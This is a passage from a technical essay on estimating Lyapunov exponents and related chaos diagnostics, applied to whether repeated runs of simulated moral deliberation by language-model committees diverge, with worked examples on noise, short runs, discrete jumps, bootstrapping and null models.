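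The choice of distance measure does not affect the estimated rate in the limit of many rounds. *The Lyapunov Characteristic Exponents and their computation* (Skokos, 2008) shows that switching between ordinary distance measures changes the ratio d(T)/d(0) by at most a fixed factor, and the logarithm of that factor divided by T goes to zero as T grows. In short runs the choice does matter. If one measure gives a ratio twice as large as another, the two estimates differ by (ln 2)/20 ≈ 0.03 after 20 rounds but by (ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.35 after two.

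Physicists often quote 1/λ, the time a small gap takes to grow by a factor of e ≈ 2.7. Schreiber warns against reading this time as the average time for which one can predict a process. Some states are much more unstable than others, and the inverse of an average rate is not the average of the inverse rates.

### Why short runs give different exponents

Without the limits, the same expression is the *finite-time Lyapunov exponent*:

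$$\lambda_T=\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{d(T)}{d(0)} .$$

The estimated rate depends on where the runs start and how long they last. For example, if the distance between two runs is equally likely to triple or to shrink by a quarter in each round, regardless of earlier rounds, the exponent is the average of ln 3 and ln 0.75, which is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. Estimates from individual pairs of runs scatter around this value.

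| Rounds | Standard deviation of the finite-time exponent | Chance that a pair ends closer than it started |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.35 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.07 | negligible |

The standard deviation falls as 1/√T because the rounds are independent. Rounds in real processes are less independent, but Schreiber cites a proof by Bailey, Ellner and Nychka that finite-time exponents also obey a central limit theorem in chaotic systems with noise.

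Ho, Armúa and Berera (2019), in *Fluctuations of Lyapunov exponents in homogeneous and isotropic turbulence*, measured such a distribution in simulations of turbulent fluids. One long simulation gave them 11,863 finite-time exponents, which roughly followed a bell curve. Across their simulations, the standard deviation was about 20% of the mean and hardly changed when they varied the time over which they measured each exponent. This is probably because many of these periods were so short that the growth rate barely varied within them, so lengthening them added little new information. Doubling the number of rounds in a debate may likewise add little information if the participants spend the extra rounds on the same argument.

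Averaging distances before taking the logarithm can also overestimate the rate. In the example with tripling and shrinking, the mean distance between runs grows by a factor of (3 + 0.75)/2 = 1.875 per round, while the typical distance grows by a factor of 1.5. After ten rounds, the mean has grown 537-fold and the typical distance only 58-fold, because a few pairs that tripled repeatedly dominate the mean. Fitting a line to the logarithm of D(T), which is a mean distance, would give a rate of 0.63 per round instead of 0.41.

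The researcher should therefore take the logarithm of each distance before averaging. This amounts to using the geometric mean of the distances, as Jalan, Feng and colleagues (2026) do in *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* for pairs of runs of a simulated network. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, they add a tiny constant, matched to the computer's rounding error, to every distance. Reflection runs that choose among a few fixed options will often have distances of exactly zero, and there is no equally natural constant for them.

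### Following two runs and resetting the gap

Hénon and Heiles, who studied models of stellar motion, introduced the comparison of two nearby runs as a test for chaos. According to Skokos, researchers who used it in the early studies started two runs about 0.0000001 to 0.000001 apart and watched whether the distance grew in proportion to time or exponentially. Saturation limits how long this can go on. Giancarlo Benettin and colleagues developed the standard way around it in the late 1970s, which is to keep pulling the second run back:

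1. Start a reference run, and a second run at a small distance $d_0$ from it.
2. Continue both for τ rounds and measure the new distance, $d_1$.
3. Record ln($d_1$/$d_0$).
4. Move the second run back to a distance $d_0$ from the reference run, in the direction in which it now lies.
5. Repeat from step 2. After k repetitions, add up the logarithms and divide by the total time:

$$\lambda\approx\frac{1}{k\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{d_i}{d_0}.$$

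The table shows this for the logistic map, starting at x = 0.3, with the gap reset to 0.001 at the start of every round.

| Round | Reference run before the round | Gap after the round | ln(gap/0.001) | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.00160 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.840 | 0.00272 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.538 | 0.00030 | −1.21 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.994 | 0.00396 | 1.38 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.00382 | 1.34 | 0.59 |
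| 6 | 0.088 | 0.00330 | 1.19 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 0.321 | 0.00144 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.872 | 0.00297 | 1.09 | 0.70 |

The estimate after eight rounds, 0.70, is close to the correct 0.69, but that is partly luck. The estimate was 0.08 after round 3, when the reference run passed near 0.5, where this rule brings neighbouring runs together.

When the state consists of several numbers, the first rounds can also distort the estimate. Boffetta and colleagues point out that a perturbation needs time to turn toward the direction of fastest growth. In the earlier example of transient growth, with a case and a principle, λ is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. Two runs that start with a difference of (0, 1) are still further apart after five rounds than at the start, so their finite-time exponent is positive. Over all 20 rounds it is −0.44. Discarding the first ten rounds and measuring over the next ten gives −0.62, which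 is much closer to λ.

The researcher must also choose the gap and the time between resets. *Optimal conditions for the numerical calculation of the largest Lyapunov exponent* (2013) proposes criteria for both, because poor choices give wrong exponents. Researchers who know the equations of a process usually calculate how an infinitesimal difference evolves, so they don't have to choose a gap. *Detecting bifurcations in dynamical systems with CROCKER plots* (2022) treats exponents calculated this way as the ground truth for judging estimates from data.

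### Working from a single record

Often there is only one record, such as a recording of a patient's heartbeat, and no way to start a second run. Researchers can then find two times when the process was in nearly the same state and treat the stretches that followed as a pair of runs.

One measured number rarely describes the whole state, so the researcher first combines several successive measurements. With three per state, for example, the state at round 10 is the list of values at rounds 8, 9 and 10. Mathematicians have proved that such lists can represent the true states under certain conditions, but Schreiber notes that the proofs assume an endless record without noise.

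Alan Wolf and colleagues (1985) adapted Benettin's procedure to such a record. Skokos describes the steps:

1. Find an earlier or later state that lies close to the starting state.
2. Follow both stretches of the record until they have moved a certain distance apart, and record the logarithm of the growth.
3. Look for a replacement neighbour that lies close to the current state and in nearly the same direction as the old one.
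4. Continue to the end of the record, add up the logarithms and divide by the total time.

A good replacement neighbour is hard to find in a limited record, and Skokos considers the results imprecise. The results also depend on many settings, including how far the neighbours may separate and how much the direction may change. Schreiber's more basic objection is that the procedure produces an exponent without checking whether the distances grow exponentially.

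Rosenstein and colleagues (1993) and Kantz (1994) independently found a simpler approach that includes this check. In Rosenstein's version, the researcher finds each state's nearest neighbour in the record, excluding neighbours that are close only because they are a moment earlier or later. The researcher then averages the logarithm of the distance between neighbours after one round, two rounds and so on, and plots this average against the number of rounds. If part of the curve is straight, the slope of that part is the exponent.

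Kantz used all neighbours within a chosen radius, as *NoLiTiA* (2021), a guide to analysis software, explains. In symbols, with $s_n$ for the measurement at round n, $U_n$ for the set of rounds at which the state lay within that radius of the state at round n, and N for the number of states used,

$$S(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\ln\left(\frac{1}{|U_n|}\sum_{m\in U_n}\left|s_{n+k}-s_{m+k}\right|\right).$$

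The inner sum averages the distance to the neighbours k rounds later, and the outer sum averages the logarithms over the record. In *Practical implementation of nonlinear time series methods*, which describes a widely used software package, the slope counts as an exponent only if it stays the same for different radii and when each state includes more measurements. On data from a carbon dioxide laser, the method gave an exponent of about 0.38 per step.

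Choosing the straight part takes judgement. In *Detecting bifurcations*, a line through the first 25 points of one curve matched its initial slope well, but a line through the first 40 did not. Sometimes no part is straight. When Schreiber applied Kantz's formula to 2,000 intervals between a healthy person's heartbeats, similar stretches of the record diverged quickly, but the curves bent from the start, and any slope would have depended on the settings. Wolf's procedure would have given a positive exponent for the same data.

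These methods need long records because close returns are rare. The first 13 values of the logistic map from x = 0.3 are 0.300, 0.840, 0.538, 0.994, 0.022, 0.088, 0.321, 0.872, 0.448, 0.989, 0.043, 0.166 and 0.554. The two closest values, 0.994 and 0.989, are 0.005 apart. Over the next three rounds, the distance grows to 0.021, 0.078 and 0.233, which gives a rate of 1.26 per round, nearly twice the correct value. A long record would contain many such pairs, including some that pass through regions of slow growth, which would lower the average estimate.

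### Growth at a chosen scale

The *finite-size Lyapunov exponent* (Boffetta and colleagues call it finite-scale) reverses the measurement. Instead of fixing a length of time and measuring how much a gap grows, the researcher fixes the amount of growth and measures how long it takes. If τ(δ) is the time in which a gap grows from δ to rδ, the exponent at scale δ is

$$\lambda(\delta)=\frac{\ln r}{\tau(\delta)} .$$

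To measure the rate of separation at a scale δ, a researcher starts two runs with a gap well below δ, so that the difference has time to settle into its natural direction. The researcher records when the gap first reaches δ and when it first reaches rδ, then repeats this for a series of scales.

This exponent separates chaos from random drift quite well. The next table uses r = 2. The chaotic process is the logistic growth curve of the previous section, with λ = ln 2 and a ceiling of 0.5. The drifting process adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to each run in every round. Its times are how long the typical difference takes to double.

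| Growth of the gap | Chaos: rounds needed | Chaos: λ(δ) | Drift: rounds needed | Drift: λ(δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 1.03 | 0.67 | 6 | 0.116 |
| 0.02 to 0.04 | 1.06 | 0.65 | 24 | 0.029 |
| 0.04 to 0.08 | 1.13 | 0.61 | 96 | 0.007 |

Under chaos, the exponent hardly changes at small scales and falls only as the gap nears the ceiling (to 0.27 for growth from 0.2 to 0.4). Under drift, it falls by a factor of four each time the scale doubles. A steep slope doesn't prove drift, because the exponent would also keep rising toward smaller scales if small errors grew faster than large ones, as in the argument about the atmosphere that Palmer explains.

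Boffetta and colleagues used the finite-size exponent to find barriers in moving fluids. They tested it on a simple model of a meandering current like the Gulf Stream. At some settings no particle can cross the current, and at others particles cross freely. Maps of the finite-size exponent showed the change from one regime to the other once the researchers set the upper distance, rδ, to about the width of the current. Pairs of particles that a barrier kept together never reached that distance, so their exponent was zero. Maps of the finite-time exponent didn't show the change.

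Basins of attraction could show up in the same way. Suppose moral reflection has two attractors, and rδ is somewhat less than the distance between them. Pairs that settle at the same attractor may never get that far apart, so their exponent would be zero, while pairs that start on opposite sides of the boundary between the basins would have a positive exponent. The researcher should therefore report the share of pairs that never reach rδ alongside the average exponent.

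### Which methods suit reflection runs?

A deliberation of 20 rounds is far too short for the single-record methods, and more data from the same deliberation might not help. Those methods need a process whose rules stay the same throughout, and a committee in its fifteenth round may be tired, bored or keen to finish. A close return may also be misleading, because a committee that holds the same preferences in round 15 as in round 4 has heard eleven more rounds of argument, which may affect what it does next.

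Benettin's procedure needs no long record of past states, but the researcher must place the second run at a chosen distance from the first. This is easy in a formal model whose state is a list of numbers, and possible in principle with the hidden states of a language model. It makes little sense with the text of a debate, because nobody knows how to edit a transcript so that its difference from another shrinks to a tenth of its size but keeps the same direction.

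Simulated reflection has one great advantage over heartbeats, which is that the researcher can restart it at will. This favours the plainest method, a direct comparison of many pairs. Wernecke, Sándor and Gros (2016), in *How to test for partially predictable chaos*, took the exponent from the slope of the average logarithmic distance between two runs that began close together. For reflection runs, the steps would be:

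1. Choose many moral questions, and for each one start a reference run and a slightly perturbed copy.
2. Measure the distance between the two in every round and take its logarithm.
3. Average the logarithms over the questions and plot the result against the round.
4. Fit a line where the plot is straight, well above the noise floor and well below the ceiling.
5. Repeat with a smaller perturbation. Under chaos, the slope should stay the same and the straight part should last longer.

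Using many questions matters more than using many perturbations of one question. Small perturbations of a single run all pass through the same stable and unstable regions, so together they give one draw from the distribution of finite-time exponents. Twenty reworded runs of the kidney case make 190 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, because each run appears in 19 of them, and they don't measure how fast views on euthanasia diverge.

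Two methods, resetting the gap and letting it grow, should give similar estimates. Ho and colleagues found similar average exponents with both methods in turbulence, but letting two simulations drift apart took much more computing time to produce a single value.

The distance at the end of the runs cannot replace a slope. Jalan and colleagues note that, after saturation, this distance reflects the size of the attractor, so a weakly chaotic process with a large attractor can end with more spread than a strongly chaotic one with a small attractor. Two language models with the same D(20) could therefore have very different exponents.

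Varying the starting gap makes final distances more informative. *Chaos in time delay systems, an educational review* (2019) describes a test that fits the final distance to a power of the starting gap, $d(0)^{\nu}$. The exponent ν is 0 under chaos and 1 in regular motion. In a model with delayed feedback, using 100 pairs of runs per gap and gaps from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-4}$, the test gave a ν of 0.001 at a chaotic setting and 0.997 at a regular one.

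This measure quantifies the comparison of start gaps in the previous section and has the same ambiguity. Settled runs with a fractal basin boundary would give a value between 0 and 1 when averaged over many questions. The test also needs starting gaps that cover several powers of ten, which rewordings can hardly provide.

### When runs come together

A negative exponent is harder to estimate than a positive one because the difference between converging runs shrinks until noise hides it, whereas under chaos the difference grows until it stands out from the noise. The faster the runs converge, the fewer rounds there are to measure. Wolf and colleagues advised against using their method for negative exponents. Many people hope moral reflection will converge, so an estimator that works only for divergence would leave out the most interesting case.

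Velichko, N'Gbo and Pham (2026), in *Equation-Free Period-Aware Forecast-Error Contraction for Estimating Negative Largest Lyapunov Exponents*, offer a method for many short runs of a process whose equations nobody knows:

1. Collect short runs from different starts and discard the first part of each.
2. Use most of the runs for training and keep the rest for testing (70% and 30% in their main experiment).
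3. For each test run, find the few training runs with the most similar recent history, and average their later values to forecast the test run.
4. Measure the forecast error at several distances into the future, and take its geometric mean over all test runs.
5. Plot the logarithm of this error against the distance into the future. The slope is the estimated exponent.

The forecast error shrinks because the test run and its neighbours converge on the same attractor, so a forecast ten rounds ahead can be more accurate than a forecast one round ahead.

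The method includes two safeguards. The first applies when the attractor is a cycle, which makes the error rise and fall with the cycle's phase. It detects the cycle's length and compares forecasts one full cycle apart. Debates in which two sides take turns may need the same treatment. The second safeguard repeats the fit after discarding different amounts of the early run and rejects a slope that appears only once, because a fit to the early rounds can be almost perfectly straight and still have the wrong slope.

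A simple demonstration used 500 runs of a version of the logistic map with a single stable point and an exponent of −0.356675. The estimate matched the exponent to six decimal places. The next test covered 112 settings of the map with negative exponents, with 5,000 runs for each. The method produced an estimate for 92 of them, with an average error of 0.025 and a median error of 0.005. The average is higher mainly because of a few settings with very strong convergence. A further test used a second map, with two variables, and estimated the exponent from one observed number at a time. Depending on which number was used, the method produced estimates for 83% to 90% of 948 settings, with average errors of about 0.01.

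Those results come from noiseless equations and thousands of runs. Even there, rounding error limited how small a separation could be measured, and the estimates tended to understate the speed of convergence. Velichko and colleagues expect noise to hide strong convergence sooner, but they have not yet tested the method on noisy data or real experiments. The method also needs new starting points or new disturbances to extract an exponent from a single run that has already settled, because no separation is left to shrink.

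Simulated reflection does not need the forecasting step, because the researcher can create pairs directly and watch them converge. The method might be more useful for surveys of people, where researchers cannot create pairs but thousands of respondents may answer the same moral questions several times. Researchers would then treat two respondents with similar answers so far as neighbours, although their reasons could be quite different.

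In the noisy attractor from the previous section, noise keeps the typical difference between runs from shrinking below a floor, which distorts the estimated exponent. The correct exponent is −0.22. For two runs that start 1 apart, the typical differences give estimates of −0.21 after one round, −0.14 after ten and −0.07 after twenty, so the longest experiment gives the worst estimate. Identical reruns can correct this if we subtract their squared typical difference from that of the perturbed runs at the same length. After five rounds this leaves 0.157 − 0.050 = 0.107. Its square root is 0.8 to the fifth power, a shrinkage of exactly a fifth per round, which gives the correct exponent. The subtraction is exact only because this process is linear and its noise has the same strength everywhere.

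## What goes wrong when runs are short, noisy and discrete?

Shimao and colleagues estimated the rate of separation by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of D(T) over rounds 3 to 20. When they gave commercial models the same health-policy scenario about 20 times, the slope was between 0.022 and 0.095 per round, depending on the committee's make-up. A positive slope means exponential separation if log D(T) rises in a straight line. But one can fit a line to any curve, and several processes without exponential growth give slopes in this range.

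### Positive slopes without exponential growth

The following calculation is an illustration and not a published result. The slope of the least-squares line over rounds 3 to 20 is

$$b=\frac{\sum_{T=3}^{20}(T-11.5)\,\ln D(T)}{\sum_{T=3}^{20}(T-11.5)^2},$$

where 11.5 is the middle of the range. The bottom sum is 484.5. If spread grows linearly, ln D(T) is ln T plus a constant, the top sum is 49.3, and the slope is 0.102. If spread grows as the square root of T, as in random drift, every logarithm is half as large and the slope is 0.051. The fit looks good in both cases, since the line accounts for 94% of the variation in ln D(T).

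| Process | Slope, rounds 3–20 | Slope, rounds 3–10 | Slope, rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| Random drift | 0.051 | 0.084 | 0.033 |
| Linear growth | 0.102 | 0.167 | 0.066 |
| Sudden jumps | 0.092 | 0.157 | 0.056 |
| One attractor with noise | 0.030 | 0.061 | 0.014 |

In the jump process, two runs stay together until they jump a fixed distance apart, with a 2% chance of jumping in each round. In the last process, identical runs start at the attractor, and each round shrinks a run's distance from the attractor by 5% and adds noise. The correct exponent for that process is ln 0.95 ≈ −0.051, so the fitted slope has the wrong sign.

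Two of the committees that Shimao and colleagues tested had slopes of 0.052 and 0.054, almost exactly what random drift would give. For 20 drifting runs whose state is three weights that add up to 1, the slope has a standard deviation of roughly 0.009, so most such experiments would give a slope between 0.03 and 0.07. Pure drift is therefore a poor explanation of the lowest and highest slopes, 0.022 and 0.095, but a noisy attractor could produce the lowest and sudden jumps could produce the highest. None of this shows that the committees were drifting or jumping. Shimao and colleagues call the slope an operational index of instability and don't claim to have proved chaos.

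Even without noise, two committees' preferences could drift apart as if each were receiving its own random shifts. Each committee is deterministic, so every rerun is identical, but once the two have written different sentences, each may raise arguments that have little to do with the other's.

A simple check is to fit the two halves of the range separately, as in the last two columns. The slopes are equal under exponential growth, and in the other processes the second is less than half the first. Chaotic runs also slow down near saturation, so a falling slope rules out purely exponential growth but not chaos.

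### Too few rounds

Two short runs may end before the difference between them has turned toward the direction of fastest growth. Boffetta and colleagues note that the time this takes is usually unknown and can vary with the starting point. When many quantities are involved, it may be as long as 1/λ, the time a small difference takes to grow by a factor of e.

The resulting error can go in either direction. In the earlier example of transient growth, a process that brings runs together seemed to drive them apart. For the opposite error, suppose that the difference between two runs has two perpendicular parts. One starts at 1% of the gap and grows at a rate of 0.3 per round. The other starts at nearly the full gap and shrinks by a fifth each round. The total distance falls until round 9 and doesn't exceed its starting value until round 16. A researcher who stopped after eight rounds would report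 an exponent of −0.20 when the true exponent is +0.3.

If researchers can rewind the process, Boffetta and colleagues recommend introducing the perturbation earlier and starting the measurement once the difference has settled into its natural direction. If they can't, they can average over perturbations in many directions. In a debate, the first method means making the rewording in round 1 and ignoring the first few rounds, which leaves fewer rounds to measure in an already short debate.

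Saturation makes later rounds unusable for estimating the exponent, and the fastest processes lose the most rounds. Suppose two committees start with a spread of 0.05, have a ceiling of 0.5, and follow the logistic curve. The first has an exponent of 0.69 and reaches half its ceiling after about three rounds. The second has an exponent of 0.1 and needs about 22. Fitting a line over rounds 3 to 20 gives 0.026 for the first and 0.073 for the second. The first committee is seven times as unstable but appears more stable, because most of its line describes its plateau. Comparisons between committees therefore need a fitting range based on the spread, for example from twice the noise floor to a fifth of the ceiling, rather than a fixed set of rounds.

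Short runs also make the usual error bars unreliable. *Finite-Time Chaos Diagnostics and Noise-Induced Basin Merging in a Two-Dimensional Map* (2026) gives formulas for the mean, variance and bias of the bell curve that finite-time exponents approach as runs get longer. But *Characteristic distributions of finite-time Lyapunov exponents* reports that in the logistic map the distribution is far from typical below about ten steps and changes greatly with each added step. For runs that short, an interval of two standard deviations either side of the mean may cover much more or much less than 95% of the estimates.

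Even a correct positive exponent may describe only a passing phase. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, ran language models in a loop that fed each model a weighted blend of its possible next words instead of one chosen word. A setting counted as chaotic if its exponent exceeded 0.001 and the loop had no repeating cycle of up to 32 steps. About 30% of the settings in one large scan passed. Jones then followed a random sample of these for 100,000 steps, and only 74% stayed chaotic. These loops had a fixed prompt and no growing conversation, so the figure doesn't carry over to debates, but it shows how often a long transient can pass a limited test for chaos.

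### Noise in the deliberation and noise in the measurement

Noise makes the exponent infinite in the limit, but in a real experiment the estimate is finite and depends on the starting gap. If each run's state drifts randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05 per round, the correct exponent is 0 when both runs receive the same noise.

| Starting gap | Estimate after 1 round | Estimate after 20 rounds |
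|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.97 | 0.17 |
| 0.001 | 4.26 | 0.29 |
| 0.0001 | 6.56 | 0.40 |

The definition requires ever smaller gaps, but here each reduction makes the estimate worse. Schreiber notes that if noise is very weak, there may be a range of distances, above the noise and below the ceiling, where runs still separate exponentially. In this example, the noise moves two runs about 0.07 apart in a single round and the ceiling is 0.5, so the range covers less than three doublings.

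Noise in the measurement has the opposite effect. Suppose the true gap between two runs grows from 0.02 at a rate of 0.1 per round, and each measurement of a run's preferences has an error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Between rounds 3 and 20, the true gap grows 5.5-fold. The typical measured gap grows only 2.2-fold, from 0.076 to 0.164, because the early measured gap is almost entirely measurement error. The estimated rate is 0.045, less than half the correct one. Asking the same question several times at each point and averaging the answers reduces this error, but not the noise in the deliberation, which has already changed the run's preferences.

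A third error arises when researchers choose pairs because they look close. In a list of 1,000 independent random numbers between 0 and 1, each number is on average about 0.0005 from the one closest to it in value, but the numbers that come right after those two in the list are on average 1/3 apart. A researcher who read this as exponential growth would find a rate of 6.5 per round, followed by a plateau. Something similar would happen in a survey that matched people by their answers. Some pairs would match only because one person answered carelessly that day, and they would seem to drift apart by the next session even if nobody had changed their mind. Researchers can avoid this by matching people on one set of answers and measuring the starting gap on another.

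Sometimes noise makes a regular process look chaotic at every scale the researcher can observe. *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* compares a chaotic map, whose exponent is ln 2.4 ≈ 0.88, to a noisy map made of 10,000 short segments. Each segment has a slope of 0.9, so without noise two nearby runs on the same segment come together. At distances larger than the noise, which has a size of 0.0001, the finite-size exponents of the two maps were practically indistinguishable. At smaller distances, the chaotic map's exponent stayed constant, while the noisy map's exponent kept rising as the distance shrank.

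*Chaos or Noise* proposes describing how a process behaves at each scale, since nobody can measure at the infinitely fine resolution that the usual definitions of chaos require. For example, an experiment on committees could support the claim that preferences separate exponentially at scales between 0.05 and 0.2. It may be impossible to tell whether the deliberation is chaotic in the usual sense, but that may matter little to someone who only wants to know how far a rewording can move the outcome.

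### Sudden jumps and exact zeros

Language models write one word fragment at a time, and committees often choose among a few options. Small differences may therefore have no effect until they change one of these choices.

Jones's analysis helps to explain why. When two candidate words compete, the sensitivity of the blended output to a small change is proportional to

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\theta},$$

where p is the probability of the first word and θ is the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours the more probable word. Suppose that the model's raw score for the first word is 1 higher than for the second. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 reduces this factor from 0.20 to about 0.0005. If the two scores are equal, the same change raises it from 0.25 to 2.5. At a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the top word, an infinitesimal change has no effect on the text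 except at an exact tie.

The Lyapunov exponent concerns infinitesimal gaps, so for the text of such a model it would be minus infinity almost everywhere. A rewording is a finite change, though, and can still redirect the whole debate. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* tested finite changes by shifting a model's internal activations by various amounts. Where the top two candidates for the next word fragment were nearly tied, the text changed within the next ten fragments in 604 of 5,120 trials, and larger shifts changed it more often. Where one candidate was far ahead, the text changed in none of 2,560 trials. In follow-up runs where the shift had left the text unchanged, the median difference in the committee's later preferences was exactly zero.

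Other systems also respond differently to small and large perturbations. *Stable chaos in fluctuation driven neural circuits* (2014) found that finite perturbations in simulated networks of neurons can grow faster than the Lyapunov exponent implies. Researchers should therefore use perturbations as large as the ones they care about, even though the exponent is defined for infinitesimal ones.

Averaging over pairs can hide jumps. In the jump process in the first table, no pair separates gradually, but D(T) rises smoothly because different pairs jump in different rounds. To check for this, a researcher can line up the pairs by the round in which they first differ, instead of by round number, before averaging. The resulting curve still rises gradually if the pairs separate gradually, but has a step if they jump. *Chaos in reason* found such a step in a reasoning model.

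Pairs that haven't separated are a problem for any method that takes the logarithm of each distance, because zero has no logarithm and the tiny constant used in its place may determine the result. Suppose that 80% of pairs are identical in round 3 and 40% in round 20, and that all the others are 0.5 apart. Replacing the zeros with 0.01 gives an average growth rate of 0.09 per round, while 0.000001 gives 0.31 and 0.000000000001 gives 0.63. Leaving the zeros out gives a growth rate of 0, even though the number of pairs that differ has tripled, because those pairs are 0.5 apart in both rounds.

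Velichko and colleagues avoid part of the problem by rejecting a fit when too many of its errors are exactly zero or too small for the computer to resolve. This rule would discard most data from committees that vote among three options. It is better to report two curves, one for the share of pairs that differ at all and one for the distance within the pairs that differ. In the example, the first curve rises from 20% to 60% and the second is flat, and together they describe the process completely.

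### When a few pairs dominate the average

In the earlier example with tripling and shrinking distances, averaging before taking the logarithm raised the rate from 0.41 to 0.63. The higher rate is also hard to measure. After 20 rounds, about 63% of the expected mean comes from pairs that tripled in at least 16 of them, and only 0.6% of pairs do so. An experiment with 100 independent pairs has a 55% chance of including no such pairs. Without them, the measured rate would usually be well below 0.63, so the same process would seem more unstable in a larger experiment.

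The process sets a ceiling on how far apart a pair can move, which limits this effect. But the fastest pairs reach it first, so growth in the mean slows while typical pairs are still separating at their original rate.

With several attractors, the mean distance can rise while the mean of the logarithms falls. This happens in the earlier example with 17 runs at one attractor and 3 at the other, because the logarithms for pairs that share an attractor fall without limit. A plot of all 190 distances in each round would show both the pairs that share an attractor and the pairs that don't.

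### Twenty runs, not 190 measurements

Treating the 190 pairs as independent makes results look more certain than they are. Suppose each run independently has a 15% chance of ending at attractor B and otherwise ends at attractor A, and the attractors are a distance of 1 apart. The expected spread is 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.255. The standard error of the measured spread would be 0.03 if the pairs were independent, but it is 0.11 because they share runs. The spread is 0.10 if one run ends at B and 0.39 if five do, and neither result would be surprising.

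The usual remedy is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The units must be whole runs:

1. Draw 20 runs at random from the original 20, allowing the same run to come up more than once.
2. Keep every round of each run, and calculate D(T) from the drawn runs.
3. Fit the slope again.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and see how much the slope varies.

Shimao and colleagues resampled whole runs in this way for their confidence intervals. Resampling pairs would bring back the false precision, and resampling rounds would break up the sequence that the slope describes. Any two of the drawn runs have a 1 in 20 chance of being copies of the same original, at a distance of zero. These zero distances lower D(T) by about 5% in every round, which hardly affects the slope, but any method that takes the logarithm of each distance fails unless the researcher leaves those pairs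 out.

Runs on the same question also have a lot in common. The 10,240 trials in the main experiment of *Low-Margin Branch Points* came from only five points in the deliberation, and the paper warns that its intervals don't describe how the result would vary across other prompts, models or set-ups. To generalize about moral reflection, researchers would have to resample the questions first and then the runs within each question. With two or three questions, the interval would rightly be very wide.

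### How much data is enough?

Published minimum lengths concern single records, where the researcher has to wait for the process to return close to an earlier state. Eckmann and Ruelle (1992), in *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems*, set out the best-known limit. In the form given by *How to avoid potential pitfalls in recurrence plot based data analysis* (2010), a record of N points must satisfy

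$$\log N > D_2\,\log\frac{1}{\rho}.$$

Here ρ is the size of a neighbourhood as a fraction of the attractor's size, and $D_2$ is the attractor's dimension, roughly the number of independent quantities needed to locate the process on it. A neighbourhood of relative size ρ contains about $N\rho^{D_2}$ points, and if this number is below 1, a state has no neighbours to follow. With ρ = 0.1, a record of 20 rounds is long enough only if the dimension is below 1.3.

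That is a bare minimum. The same guide cites a rule of thumb of between $10^{D_2}$ and $30^{D_2}$ points, which is 1,000 to about 30,000 for three dimensions. *The prediction of future from the past* (2012) describes a stricter proposal of $42^{D}$ points, which exceeds 100 million for five dimensions. It also reports that many researchers overlooked these limits in the 1980s and published misleading results, some in important journals. More data doesn't fully solve the problem, because every algorithm for Lyapunov exponents has settings that the user must choose, and the results are often extremely sensitive to them, according to *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (2015).

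Researchers who can restart a deliberation aren't directly subject to these limits, but they still need enough starting points to cover the states the process visits, because an exponent is an average over all those states. The limits apply in full to records of people, such as a diary or the minutes of an ethics committee, and rule out using the single-record methods on them.

### Rival curves and null models

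Researchers should compare exponential growth with alternatives before they report a rate. They can fit several curves to D(T), such as an exponential, a power of T and a logistic curve, and see which fits best. Exponential growth gives a straight line on a plot of ln D(T) against T. A power of T gives a straight line on a plot of ln D(T) against ln T, with a slope of 0.5 for random drift.

Twenty runs on one question are seldom enough to distinguish square-root growth from an exponential curve. Over rounds 3 to 20, the best exponential fit to square-root growth is about 19% too high in round 3 and within 10% of the correct value in every other round. The spread of 20 drifting runs has a sampling error of about 11% in any one round, which is larger than the misfit everywhere except round 3. Averaging over 12 questions would reduce the error to about 3%, provided that the curve has the same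 shape for all of them.

Forecasting distinguishes the curves better. If a researcher fits an exponential to square-root growth in rounds 3 to 12 and extends it to round 20, the forecast is 48% too high. An exponential would also overestimate growth in chaotic runs that are about to saturate, so the comparison should include the logistic curve.

Comparing each round with the next uses more of the data. In a linear process with independent noise in each run, the average squared distance between runs, v, obeys

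$$v(T+1)=g\,v(T)+s,$$

where s is the squared distance that noise adds each round. Random drift gives g = 1, a single attractor gives g < 1, and a process that amplifies differences gives g > 1 while the spread is small. Fitting both numbers separates amplification from noise, which a single slope can't do. Measurement errors in v pull the estimate of g downward, however, so noisy data can hide amplification.

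A *null model* takes account of several of these errors at once. It is a simulated process that resembles the real one but has no instability. For a set of 20 committees, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a rule without instability, such as random drift or a pull toward one attractor, and set the size of its noise from identical reruns.
2. Simulate 20 runs of 20 rounds. Keep the weights between 0 and 1 and round them as the real participants do.
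3. Calculate the slope exactly as for the real data, with the same distance measure, average and range of rounds.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the simulated slope is at least as large as the real one.

If 300 of the 1,000 simulations give a slope at least as large as the real one, the real slope is no evidence of instability, however straight the line looks. The simulations have the same ceiling, zeros and dependence among pairs as the data, so the researcher doesn't have to correct for each separately.

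A slope of 0.095 would be very unusual under a null model of pure drift but ordinary under one with sudden jumps, so a researcher who tested only drift might wrongly conclude that small differences grow exponentially. Noise can also change the process being modelled. *Finite-Time Chaos Diagnostics* identifies a critical range of noise at which two basins in its map merge, so runs that would otherwise have stayed apart can mix. A null model with two attractors therefore needs the right amount of noise as well as the right attractors. With too little noise, its runs never switch basins, and the real runs will seem less dependent on their starting points than the null model predicts.

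## Do formal models of reflective equilibrium bring different starts together?

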